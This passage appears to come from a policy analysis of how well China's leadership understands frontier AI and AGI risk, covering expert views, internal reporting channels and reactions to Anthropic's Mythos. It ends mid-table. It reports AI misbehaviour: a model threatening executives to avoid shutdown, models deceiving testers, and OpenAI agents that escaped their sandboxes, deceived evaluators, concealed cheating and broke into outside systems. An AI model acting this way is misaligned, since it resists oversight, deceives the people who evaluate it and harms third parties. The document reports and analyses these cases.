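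Beijing also isn't solely to blame for the thin results. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Because Trump resisted, a weak agreement is little evidence of how much Beijing would have accepted. Xi's calls for cooperation are also hard to interpret, since he could make them knowing that Trump would probably refuse anything demanding.

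The new institutions may eventually provide better evidence. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, and the incident channel lets each government warn the other. Setting up a channel demands almost nothing of either government. But if Beijing used it to report that a Chinese model had escaped from a test or deceived its developers, it would give Washington embarrassing information about China's own industry. Beijing would be unlikely to do that unless it took the danger seriously.

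## What Chinese scientists, advisers and company heads say

Chinese scientists and executives often say what they expect AI to become, which budgets and summits don't show. Some of them have lectured to the Politburo or sit on government committees.

| Speaker | Post | Closeness to power | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng Nanning | Professor, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Lectured to the Politburo in April 2025 | AGI must perceive and act in the physical and social world |
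| Gao Wen | Computer scientist, Peking University | Once briefed Xi on AI | The field is moving from "weak" to "strong" AI |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | Heads a national expert committee on AI governance | Self-improving AI could pass beyond human control |
| Sun Weimin | Chief engineer, Cyberspace Administration of China | Serving official | Large models are overhyped |
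| Zhu Songchun | Director of BIGAI | Runs a state-backed institute | Bigger language models won't lead to AGI |
| Di Dongsheng | Professor of international studies, Renmin University | Meets officials from several ministries | The "singularity" may never arrive |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher, Chinese Academy of Sciences | People's Daily has interviewed him | Superintelligence could be catastrophic |
| Mei Hong | Professor, Peking University | Former head of the China Computer Federation | Enthusiasts generalize from isolated successes |
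| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of DeepSeek | Attended a symposium that Xi chaired | AGI is the company's goal |

People close to the leadership disagree about AI. Sun said in April 2025 that large models were still a long way from being production tools (Fu 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*). Xue, who also has an official role, talks about AI that evolves beyond human understanding.

### Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the fear of losing control

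Xue, a scholar of public policy rather than a computer scientist, discussed AI risk on Shanghai television in August 2026. Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026) summarizes the conversation. The argument is that people know exactly what nuclear weapons do, but much about AI is unknown. The biggest worry is recursive self-improvement, because AI might evolve on its own and the danger would become uncontrollable past some critical line. Xue suggested technical red lines like the safety standards for nuclear non-proliferation. He had already signed a 2024 article in *Science* calling for brakes on AI.

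The summary doesn't separate Xue's words from the presenter's or indicate how close the critical line might be. But it means the head of a national AI committee was discussing self-improving AI on television a month before the safety framework described it as a trend that had already emerged.

Zeng has gone further in public, signing both the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in finding Chinese allies, but anyone can check the signatures.

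Developers now teach models human values mainly by having people judge the models' answers and training the models to produce more of what people prefer. In his interview with People's Daily, which China Daily excerpted in English, Zeng said he expects this to fail with a superintelligence, which might be self-aware and have thoughts that people can't follow. He would prefer AI to develop empathy and altruism of its own. He also described AGI as a tool with broad uses and superintelligence as something closer to a living being, so an official could accept all of his warnings and still fund AGI.

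Senior Chinese scientists follow American safety research closely. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models. Fu reports that Yao cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down, evidently in one of Anthropic's experiments.

Gao's view is less clear. His 2025 reference to a move from "weak AI to strong AI" seems to be about human-level AI. However, *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) quotes the 2023 People's Daily article on general AI, which used "strong AI" for systems that combine text, images and speech and apply what they have learned to new tasks. If Gao meant the same, he may have been describing models that already existed.

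### The case against language models

Mei objects to exaggeration, but other Chinese scientists have technical objections. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them. Zhu argues that making existing models larger can't produce general intelligence, because these models have no cognitive architecture and can't reason about causes or mathematics. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon.

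Several objections are about how models learn. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it learns new ones. He adds that models don't detect their own errors or identify the causes. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences criticize backpropagation, the standard training method. It traces each error back through the whole network to adjust the connections, which takes a great deal of computation. They would improve or replace backpropagation using rules closer to the brain's, in which the timing of signals between two neurons can strengthen or weaken their connection. Zeng's own laboratory builds networks that use such rules.

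Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, says that language models don't truly understand the physical world. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says the models' abilities emerge from a fixed set of data, whereas an embodied system gains new ones by interacting with its surroundings.

Most of these criticisms date from before 2025, and only some still apply. The one about mathematics is obsolete, since GLM-5.2 solved nearly all the competition problems in CAISI's tests. Chinese laboratories still listed learning continuously without forgetting as an unsolved problem in January 2026. Some critics also have a stake in whether large models succeed. Zhu's institute exists to pursue an alternative to them, and he has complained that they draw attention away from basic research.

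Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on the shortcomings of language models as a route to AGI. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the rest. Researchers therefore make this criticism in their papers as well as to the press, but the search can't show how many share it.

In *China's AI Strategy*, Di calls AI's impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution and predicts that AI will destroy jobs without creating many new ones. But he has doubts about AGI. He thinks capability may keep approaching the singularity without ever reaching it, and he compares American hopes for it to a Daoist quest for immortality. An official who agreed with him would spend heavily on AI in mines and hospitals and feel little urgency about frontier models.

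### Intelligence that needs a body

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from systems that act in the physical world. Qian traces this idea in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* through statements by company founders, academics and heads of state-backed laboratories. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images, then give it hands and feet. In the loop he describes, the system predicts what will happen, acts, observes the result and uses it to correct itself.

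The prediction comes from a world model, which represents how things change when something acts on them. When a robot is about to push a cup, a language model can reason in sentences about what might happen, while a world model estimates where the cup will go. If the cup tips over instead of sliding, the difference between the forecast and the result becomes training data that nobody had to write down.

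Alibaba's Eddie Wu makes the argument from data most directly, saying that even a huge collection of text contains only what people have already expressed, so an AI that learns only from text will eventually run out of new material. Zhang Bo, who pioneered research on embodied AI at Tsinghua in the 1980s, expects language models that interact with people to be followed by agents that interact with virtual environments, and then by robots that interact with the physical world. He thinks researchers went wrong by treating thought as separable from the body.

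Qian suggests that China's circumstances encouraged this theory. China is short of advanced chips but has many factories and robot makers, so it is well placed to pursue a route to AGI that relies on robots. The route is also slow, which leaves time for Chinese chips to improve. Americans have plenty of chips and fewer factories, and they tend to believe in a fast route through software. Each side has reason to be suspicious of a theory that suits its circumstances, though this doesn't prove either theory wrong.

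The embodied route may not avoid the chip shortage either. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues visited the World AI Conference in July 2026 and, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, judged China's lead in robot hardware to be real and durable. They found the weak points in software and training, the parts most exposed to limits on computing power.

Chinese laboratories don't agree on this route. According to Qian, DeepSeek works on models that handle several kinds of data but shows no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central. The theory still matters for US policy because a leadership that accepted it could want AGI very much without considering a six-month lag in language models decisive.

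### What the laboratory heads want

Chan collected statements in which the heads of the leading companies say plainly that they want AGI. Liang said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Zhang Peng said that Zhipu's original purpose was to find out what AGI is, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said he named his company for its mission to reach AGI. In 2025 Wu called AGI a certainty and said that a superintelligence able to improve itself would follow.

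Chinese company heads may mean something more modest by AGI than American executives do. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Chan observes that Chinese executives don't give the very short timelines common in the United States. In 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. Liu Shengyu's September 2026 blog post suggests that some people at DeepSeek now expect faster progress, though his forecast covered only his own kind of programming.

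These statements also have commercial uses. Zhang Peng made his remarks about the loop shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public, and Wu runs a company that sells the computing power AGI would need.

Liang's remarks to investors in May 2026 are better evidence because he apparently didn't intend to publish them. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he told them in a four-hour online meeting that the company put AGI ahead of maximizing profit and would probably keep its most advanced models open. Minutes leaked in July. Nobody has publicly established that the circulating text is complete or accurate, and Liang was still addressing people whose money he wanted. But he contributed 40 percent of the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek was raising, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, and few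 founders would put that much money into a goal they didn't believe in.

Days after comments attributed to Liang about competition with the United States went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show whether officials were involved.

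Liang has some access to officials. He gave opinions on government policy at a symposium in January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. State television showed him at Xi's symposium the next month, but the official account didn't quote him, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025), so outsiders don't know whether he talked to Xi about AGI.

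Chan argues that if Beijing were hiding a race to AGI, it would probably try to stop company heads from discussing AGI so often in public. This openness counts against concealment, but only modestly, since a government could hide its own program and let companies advertise theirs.

### The AGI-Next meeting

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu held the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that leading figures saw only a slim chance of catching up. The abridged transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is more mixed. The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years.

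| Speaker | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20 percent, which he called very optimistic | US companies have 10 to 100 times as much computing power |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" | Chinese teams quickly copy and improve on proven methods |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No number, but optimistic | China caught up in internet services |
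| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No number | There is a real research gap, but younger researchers take more risks |

Only Lin gave a number, and only his answer fits the headline. Tang had been gloomier earlier in the day, when he said the gap with the United States might still be widening, because the best American models are closed and success with open models had made Chinese developers too optimistic.

The speakers stood to gain from sounding worried. One analyst suggested to Semafor that they were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200. Lin complained that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power while American companies spent theirs on research, and the moderator closed by calling for more investment. Their self-interest doesn't make their worries false, and the US government's later tests did find Chinese models several months behind.

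### Models that help to train themselves

The AGI-Next panel also discussed autonomous learning. Yao, who had previously worked at OpenAI, said it was already happening in narrow settings. As examples, he said that the coding tool Cursor retrained its model every few hours on new user data and that Anthropic's Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project. Americans cite the same facts as early signs of an intelligence explosion, but Yao expected gradual change, which makes him a clear case of informed disagreement. Lin said that progress felt exponential to users but linear to the people building the models. Tang was confident that 2026 would bring a major new method, perhaps in memory or continual learning.

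Other Chinese developers were working on self-improvement without using the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian describes a system from the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute claimed in September 2025 that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its newly added code. Qian doesn't think the developers were hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

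That reticence was fading by September. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that some Chinese laboratories were now talking on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. He called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms took AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believed. He also said the firms saw themselves as fast followers, who could leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on the results.

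### Interviews, visits and unofficial talks

Thompson spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen specialists, read the sources they sent him and published the parts he found most interesting. This is a good way to learn what specialists think, but many of them work in the United States and know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent witnesses. For example, Thompson interviewed Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, and also quoted Qian's essay, which ChinaTalk had published.

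Visitors to China hear from people who are closer to the subject but also have requests to make. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the Shanghai report, found that laboratories gave little priority to loss of control and that developers treated safety as compliance with rules. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" meant security and control of information. Two months later, the standards committee that works with the internet regulator published its detailed account of models that deceive their testers. Graylin's contacts may have dealt mostly with censorship, or official attention may have shifted quickly.

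His Chinese contacts most often asked Washington to remove companies from its export-control and sanctions lists. Several also argued that chip restrictions make AI less safe, because labs short of computing power do less testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have a reason to say so either way.

Unofficial dialogues, known as Track 2, bring together scholars and former officials who can speak more freely than diplomats. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, writes that many experts on both sides share concerns about where AI is heading. But the organizers choose the participants, and people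 who return for years probably favor cooperation more than their colleagues at home do.

In the same collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. The collection appeared in June 2026, three months after a Five-Year Plan called for exploring *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Lu may have written the essay before the plan came out, or may read the term as general-purpose AI. Either way, the description would reassure foreign readers.

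A single interview can still be valuable if the speaker has little to gain. For *Topology of "China AI"*, Wang spent three hours interviewing an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, whom she had met on a tour with other writers. He said that many people in Chinese AI were overconfident and took each setback at Meta or OpenAI as a sign that the Americans were failing. If such views reach officials, they could leave Beijing underinformed even though the technical facts are available. But the engineer is hardly typical. Wang chose him partly because he was thoughtful and bilingual, and he debates on an American forum about AI risk.

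### Surveys

Surveys could correct for these selection problems, but the available ones are old or asked the wrong people. Fu cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which most experts viewed the development of large language models negatively, and treats this as the prevailing consensus. Fu gives no sample size or question wording. The results date from March 2023, before Chinese companies had released their own chatbots, so they can't establish a consensus for 2025 or 2026.

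Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Many of China's future researchers and officials study at these universities. But the question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, and students who agreed could still fear losing control of AI.

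An older international survey did ask about timing. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among the 352 who responded, the median forecast was 28 years for those who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States. The sample included Chinese researchers working abroad, and the answers predate ChatGPT by six years. But the result should make analysts wary of assuming that Chinese scientists are naturally skeptical about human-level AI.

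### From expert belief to government belief

Expert opinion is most useful for showing which ideas Beijing could easily have heard. Zheng Nanning has explained AI to the Politburo in person, and Xue heads a national committee. At least some people near the government understand self-improving AI, though how much of that knowledge reaches the leaders is a separate question.

Qian sees signs that experts have influenced policy. The Five-Year Plan lists multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence as ways to explore AGI, much as Chinese scientists had already described the route to AGI. But "swarm intelligence" was already in the 2017 plan, so the scientists may have taken some of their vocabulary from the government. Qian also reports that state-backed laboratories use the language of AI Plus to justify AGI research. Shared language therefore often leaves it unclear whether experts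 are influencing officials or following them.

Company heads are a weaker guide to the government's views. In July 2026 laboratory leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models, while Reuters and the Financial Times were reporting that officials were considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Graylin thought the laboratories might not know about the plan, officials might disagree about it, or it might be narrower than reported. If executives don't know what officials intend for the companies' own models, the executives' hopes for AGI are poor evidence of what Xi expects.

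The views of advisers and officials range from Sun's to Xue's, so an analyst can find one to support almost any theory of what the leadership believes. It would be more informative if a known skeptic changed his mind. If Sun, whose agency oversees the rules for AI, began to describe large models as systems that might soon improve themselves, the change would be hard to explain as a pitch to investors or a scientist's bid for a grant.

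## Whether accurate information reaches the leadership

By September 2026 parts of the Chinese state understood frontier AI fairly well, but a well-read bureau official is no help to Xi if the news stops at the bureau. The claim that Beijing is underinformed is mostly a claim about the people at the top. It can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Subordinates report what their superiors want to hear.
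2. The scientists who advise the leadership made their names in older kinds of AI research.
3. Officials rarely use the best American models themselves.
4. American laboratories keep their strongest systems private.
5. Chinese successes hide the remaining gap.

The conclusion is that China's leaders underestimate frontier AI and would act differently if they knew more.

The fourth and fifth premises describe different mistakes. Leaders may underestimate the best American systems if the fourth is true, and they overestimate Chinese systems if the fifth is true. Someone who wrongly believes that Kimi K3 equals the best American model may still have a high opinion of AI. The second half of the conclusion also needs separate support, because better-informed leaders might keep the same policy.

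### The routes to the top

Politburo study sessions are the most visible way information about AI reaches the leadership, and the slowest. The Politburo held one on AI in October 2018 and the next in April 2025, and GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were all released between the two. Lecturers also prepare their texts well in advance for an audience of generalists, so a session can explain a field but can't keep leaders up to date on it.

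Internal reference reports, or *neican*, are a faster channel. State media, ministries and research institutes write these restricted reports for officials, and reporters can include things that censors would keep out of a newspaper. A leader who finds a report important may write a comment on it, called a *pishi* (批示), which subordinates treat as an instruction. *Concentrating Power to Accomplish Big Things* (Wen-Hsuan Tsai and Xingmiu Liao, 2020) describes this practice. Chinese research institutes often count these comments when evaluating staff, so an author has reason to be brief, alarming and practical. A report that an American model could break into Chinese power stations is probably more likely to draw a comment than a report that models are still improving on trend.

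Ministries also have their own institutes. The industry ministry has CAICT, whose staff have tried to reproduce misbehavior by frontier models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) studies foreign powers, and foreign specialists widely link it to the Ministry of State Security.

Companies brief officials too. The engineer in *Topology of "China AI"* said that ministries routinely collect opinions from the industries they oversee, and that any leading company can contact the State Council's ministries directly. Meetings with the leaders are more ceremonial. When Xi met entrepreneurs in February 2025, hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats, according to ChinaTalk, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng was one of many guests.

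Intelligence services might learn what none of the others can. O'Brien's *China may have accessed Mythos* cites a Semafor report that the White House restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos partly because it feared that a group linked to China had gained access. A suspicion about a group doesn't establish that the Chinese government used the model. But if the suspicion is right, somebody in China may know more about Mythos than Anthropic's published results show.

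Outsiders can describe these routes, but they can't read what travels along them. The premises therefore have to be tested indirectly.

### Flattery and the ways around it

A respectable theory supports the first premise. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which people who fear a ruler are less willing to say what they think, so the ruler's power makes it harder for him to know who really supports him. The same reasoning applies to officials reporting on their own work. In 1958 local officials exaggerated their harvests so badly that the leadership announced 375 million tons of grain, nearly double the later official figure of 200 million, and the state took grain on the basis of a surplus that didn't exist.

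Communist governments have worked on this problem for decades. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) traces how they built confidential channels through the Party, the security services and internal journalism, and also encouraged citizens to complain. With several channels, leaders don't have to rely on any one of them being accurate. A provincial secretary who leaves out a strike knows that the secret police or a Xinhua reporter may mention it.

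These corrections don't always work. After local and central officials hid the extent of SARS in 2003, China built an online system through which hospitals could report infections directly to Beijing. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. The New York Times reported in 2020 that central health officials first learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal messages from a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints, and compared the complaints with what the agency told its superiors. The agency's staff seldom invented things, but they tended to leave out accusations of corruption against well-connected officials.

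Beijing is still fighting false reporting by officials. Last spring *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, reprinted Party disciplinary notices, including one that named executives of a state aviation supplier for "deceiving the organization" (欺瞒组织). The notice is evidence that officials deceive their superiors and that their superiors sometimes find out.

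Xi also seems aware that local officials copy his enthusiasms and repeat his own slogans back to him. According to Fu, Xi complained at a conference in July 2025 that proposals for new projects always named the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should pursue them.

Wintrobe's problem is worst when only subordinates hold the facts, as when a county secretary hides a poor harvest. It should be less severe for American AI. ChatGPT's release was public and many agencies could report it independently, so nobody in China could hide it. An official who reports that an American model is dangerous also isn't admitting a personal failure, and may get a bigger budget.

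Flattery is more likely to distort what leaders hear about Chinese AI, such as how many data centers stand idle, how well domestic chips work, and how far behind a favored laboratory is. But blunt reports have got through even on Chinese AI, which suggests that bad news about it isn't forbidden. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, publicly compared OpenAI's achievement to Lionel Messi's football, saying that everyone dribbles and shoots but few do it as well. In April 2024 the computer scientist Sun Ninghui gave China's national legislature a lecture on AI, which Cowhig has translated. Sun said that the United States had long led in core AI capabilities while China followed, and that the gaps in talent, algorithms, models, data and computing power would last a long time.

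### Advisers from an earlier AI

The second premise is true as a description. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in 2025, made his name in computer vision, Gao Wen in video compression and Sun in supercomputers. Several of the critics of large language models quoted earlier had built their careers on rival methods.

But a scientist's research tradition is a poor predictor of what he will tell a leader. Andrew Yao, who warns of existential risks, is a theorist who won his Turing Award long before language models mattered. Geoffrey Hinton, in Canada, is elderly and comes from an old research tradition, and he is among the people most alarmed about AI.

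The premise is more plausible as a claim that mistakes get corrected slowly. Wang's engineer said that members of China's national academies hold a rank equivalent to a minister's, so public criticism of them is unthinkable, and that big companies and local governments defer to them too. If a senior scientist told the leadership in 2023 that language models were a dead end, there may have been no junior colleague willing to report two years later that the objection was out of date. This account comes from one anonymous engineer, but it would explain how competent advice to the leadership could become outdated without being corrected.

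### Using the models, and the models nobody outside can use

Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in China, but programmers there are fans of its coding tool, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions. Some still call the product "anti-China AI". ChinaAET (2026), a Chinese electronics publication, reported that from the start of the year Alibaba's staff could use Claude, GPT or Gemini, whichever they chose, at the company's expense, and that many programmers spent hundreds of dollars a week. Alibaba then told all staff to uninstall Anthropic's products by 10 July 2026.

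So Chinese engineers have had plenty of direct experience with the best publicly available American models. Officials probably have much less. Chen Yixin's essay treats the use of foreign AI products as a security risk, so ambitious officials will avoid them. The third premise is therefore probably correct, but officials have a fairly good substitute. Anyone in Beijing can use DeepSeek or Kimi, which are roughly as capable as American models were four to eight months earlier. An official who relies on them will have an impression of the frontier that is only months out of date.

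The fourth premise holds up best, although its best-known example partly counts against it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing. It also published detailed results. Chinese observers read them closely, and ChinaTalk found few who loudly doubted them. A center at Fudan University later reported Anthropic's figure that Mythos had sped up a piece of code by a factor of 52, and noted that skilled human researchers typically need four to eight hours for a gain of that size. Beijing could therefore learn about the model's abilities even though Anthropic had withheld it.

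A writer for Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, warned in an article translated by ChinaTalk that if the best models stop being public, trailing laboratories will lose the chance to train on their outputs and will find it harder to learn how those models solve problems. The writer also expected companies to become more secretive to prevent leaks. CAISI and UK AISI test some models with the developers' cooperation, but China has no such arrangement with American laboratories. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China complained that members of Glasswing learn about software flaws and fixes that Chinese companies must discover for themselves.

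Chinese leaders, like most American officials, depend on espionage, gossip and guesswork for what they know about models that companies haven't announced. Chinese leaders could therefore be accurately informed about everything public and still underestimate how far the leading companies have got.

### Good news about Chinese models

The fifth premise has a precedent. Before ChatGPT, many in the Party concluded from China's lead in facial recognition that the country had caught up. Wang's engineer said that just before DeepSeek's breakthrough, everyone "from top leadership down to practitioners" thought Chinese software was hopelessly backward, and several leading professors were in despair. Singer and Sheehan write that the leaders seemed surprised by their own developers' success. The leadership has been too confident, then too gloomy, then surprised, so it doesn't have a reliable way to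 measure the gap.

*从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, September 2026) surveys the state of AI for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, a group of officials and scholars, and gives some idea of what circulates among officials now. Zhou is probably the former diplomat who was once a deputy head of the Party's International Department, but the name is common, so this isn't certain. Either way, he is not known to be a serving decision-maker.

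Zhou's information about frontier AI is up to date. He gives the size of Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at once, and says it ranks fourth among 189 models tested by Artificial Analysis. He names Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, and cites the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and CyberGym. He describes experiments in which frontier models hid information and tried to avoid being shut down. Officials receive this material from their reading club, so they have very likely heard of frontier AI.

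His choice of comparisons is another matter:

- K3 is ahead of Opus 4.8 overall and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. Zhou's survey of the model race leaves out Claude Fable 5, which K3 still trailed.
- GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one CyberGym test, above GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. Barry's broader comparison still found it months behind in cyber skills.
- The hard limit on AI has moved from chips to electricity, which China has in abundance. Alibaba's Lin Junyang still saw computing power as the main obstacle in January.

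Zhou concludes that the gap "continues to narrow". Each score may be accurate, but a reader who saw only these scores would think that China had nearly caught up. Pan and Chen found the same pattern of distortion by omission, though Zhou may simply have believed the press releases.

The internet regulator has made this harder to correct. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration, listed five AI risks at a press conference on 1 September. Under the fifth, "technological hegemony", she accused some countries of fabricating test reports on large models to smear the progress of others. She named no report, but CAISI's evaluations are the best-known foreign tests that rate Chinese models below their developers' claims. An official who has heard the regulator call such tests smears will hesitate to show one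 to a minister.

Americans make the same mistake without Chinese censorship. According to Axios, David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months in June 2026, while others relied on a Stanford report's finding that the lead had largely disappeared. Chinese leaders who believe the lead has largely disappeared therefore agree with some credible Americans. The fifth premise is probably true, but it concerns the size of a gap that specialists in both countries argue about, and it doesn't imply that anyone in Beijing thinks AI is weak.

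### How the news of Mythos traveled

Mythos is the best single case for tracing how information moves through the Chinese system, because Anthropic announced it on a known day and Chinese observers had no comparable domestic model to celebrate.

Within six days, the US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve had summoned the heads of Wall Street banks, and the British and Canadian central banks were following, according to Wallstreetcn's *After the US, UK Financial Regulators Will Discuss Anthropic's New Model Risk* (2026). Chinese regulators took no comparable public step at the time, but the Chinese trade press reacted quickly. On 17 April, China Electronics News (2026), a newspaper linked to the industry ministry, explained the accidental leak, the decision to withhold the model and Project Glasswing. It reported that insiders called Mythos a "cyber-nuclear" model.

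That article mistakenly calls Mythos a "security large model" (安全大模型), as if Anthropic had built it for hacking. Anthropic had said that some of its hacking abilities came from general improvements, not deliberate training. The difference matters for judging the trend. A specialized weapon would call for a specialized defense, but if hacking ability comes with better reasoning and coding, every stronger model will have more of it, and other abilities may appear just as unexpectedly.

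By late April, Chinese security experts were beginning to warn about such models, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026). On 28 April, three weeks after Mythos, the Politburo promoted AI Plus at a meeting on the economy, according to Zhang's *Politburo Meeting Sets Tone for "15th Five-Year Plan" Start* (2026). The leaders' public message on AI was still about applying it.

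In June, Li Yan, who directs the president's office at CICIR, published an essay for foreign readers, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). He says the newest models are a "generational leap" in reasoning, decision-making and finding software flaws. He says the most immediate effect is the consolidation of American technological hegemony, and he describes Glasswing as an exclusive club that shuts out most countries. Li describes the models' capabilities accurately and spends most of the essay on who controls them.

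People with something to sell also drew attention to Mythos. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) reports that Zhou, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos the AI era's "cyber nuclear weapon" at an industry conference, said China needed its own system and offered his company's. A minister briefed by Zhou would learn that the danger was real, but would also be told that the solution was to buy 360's system. In July, Knews (2026), the news service of Shanghai's state broadcaster, told a general audience that Mythos's ability to find old software flaws had exceeded the industry's expectations.

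Officials were worried in private well before any of them said so publicly. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described officials who feared that the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, which probably relays the same anonymous sources, adds that the officials questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. It also reports that Beijing was preparing countermeasures but had no immediate plan to use them. Asking for access makes sense only if the officials think the model is as good as Anthropic claims.

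Chen Yixin named Mythos in his essay on 13 September, 159 days after the model's announcement. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) points out that Chen gave no example of an attack. JRJ's text of the essay also doesn't mention that Mythos's hacking skills came partly from general progress, which the industry newspaper had also missed in April.

### An OpenAI agent on state television

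The second test concerns an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity exercise escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang Lihong alluded to this at her press conference on 1 September. She said that agents had bypassed their sandboxes (the sealed environments where developers test them) and attacked real outside systems, and that the risk of extreme loss of control required vigilance. She mentioned several technology giants but didn't name them.

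State television gave the full story on 27 September in CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), which follows a briefing that a United Nations scientific panel had published six days earlier. The program reported that the agents had opened communications between environments that were supposed to be isolated, deceived their evaluators, tried to conceal their cheating and entered the other company's systems, all without human instruction. The scientist Zeng Yi explained that AI picks up unscrupulous methods from human writing on the internet and may use them to solve a problem without meaning any harm. The program also covered a second OpenAI agent, which had entered an Australian health statistics portal in June. Australia's prime minister had disclosed that case only four days before the broadcast.

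The account is detailed and mostly sober, and anybody with a television could watch it, which undermines the idea that censors keep such incidents from Chinese officials. It aired about two months after the event and followed a UN document. Both incidents embarrassed an American company, which makes them easy for state media to report. A similar escape at a Chinese laboratory would be a much better test of whether bad news reaches the leadership. Zhou Li, writing four days before the broadcast, still described deceptive models as something seen in laboratory experiments, so even an attentive author had missed or left out what the regulator had said three weeks earlier.

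### Response times

AI has surprised governments several times, and how long Beijing takes to react is one of the few things outsiders can measure. The table shows the time from each event to the first clear public response by a senior body or official, or by the regulator in the last case.

| Event | Response | Days | Got right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
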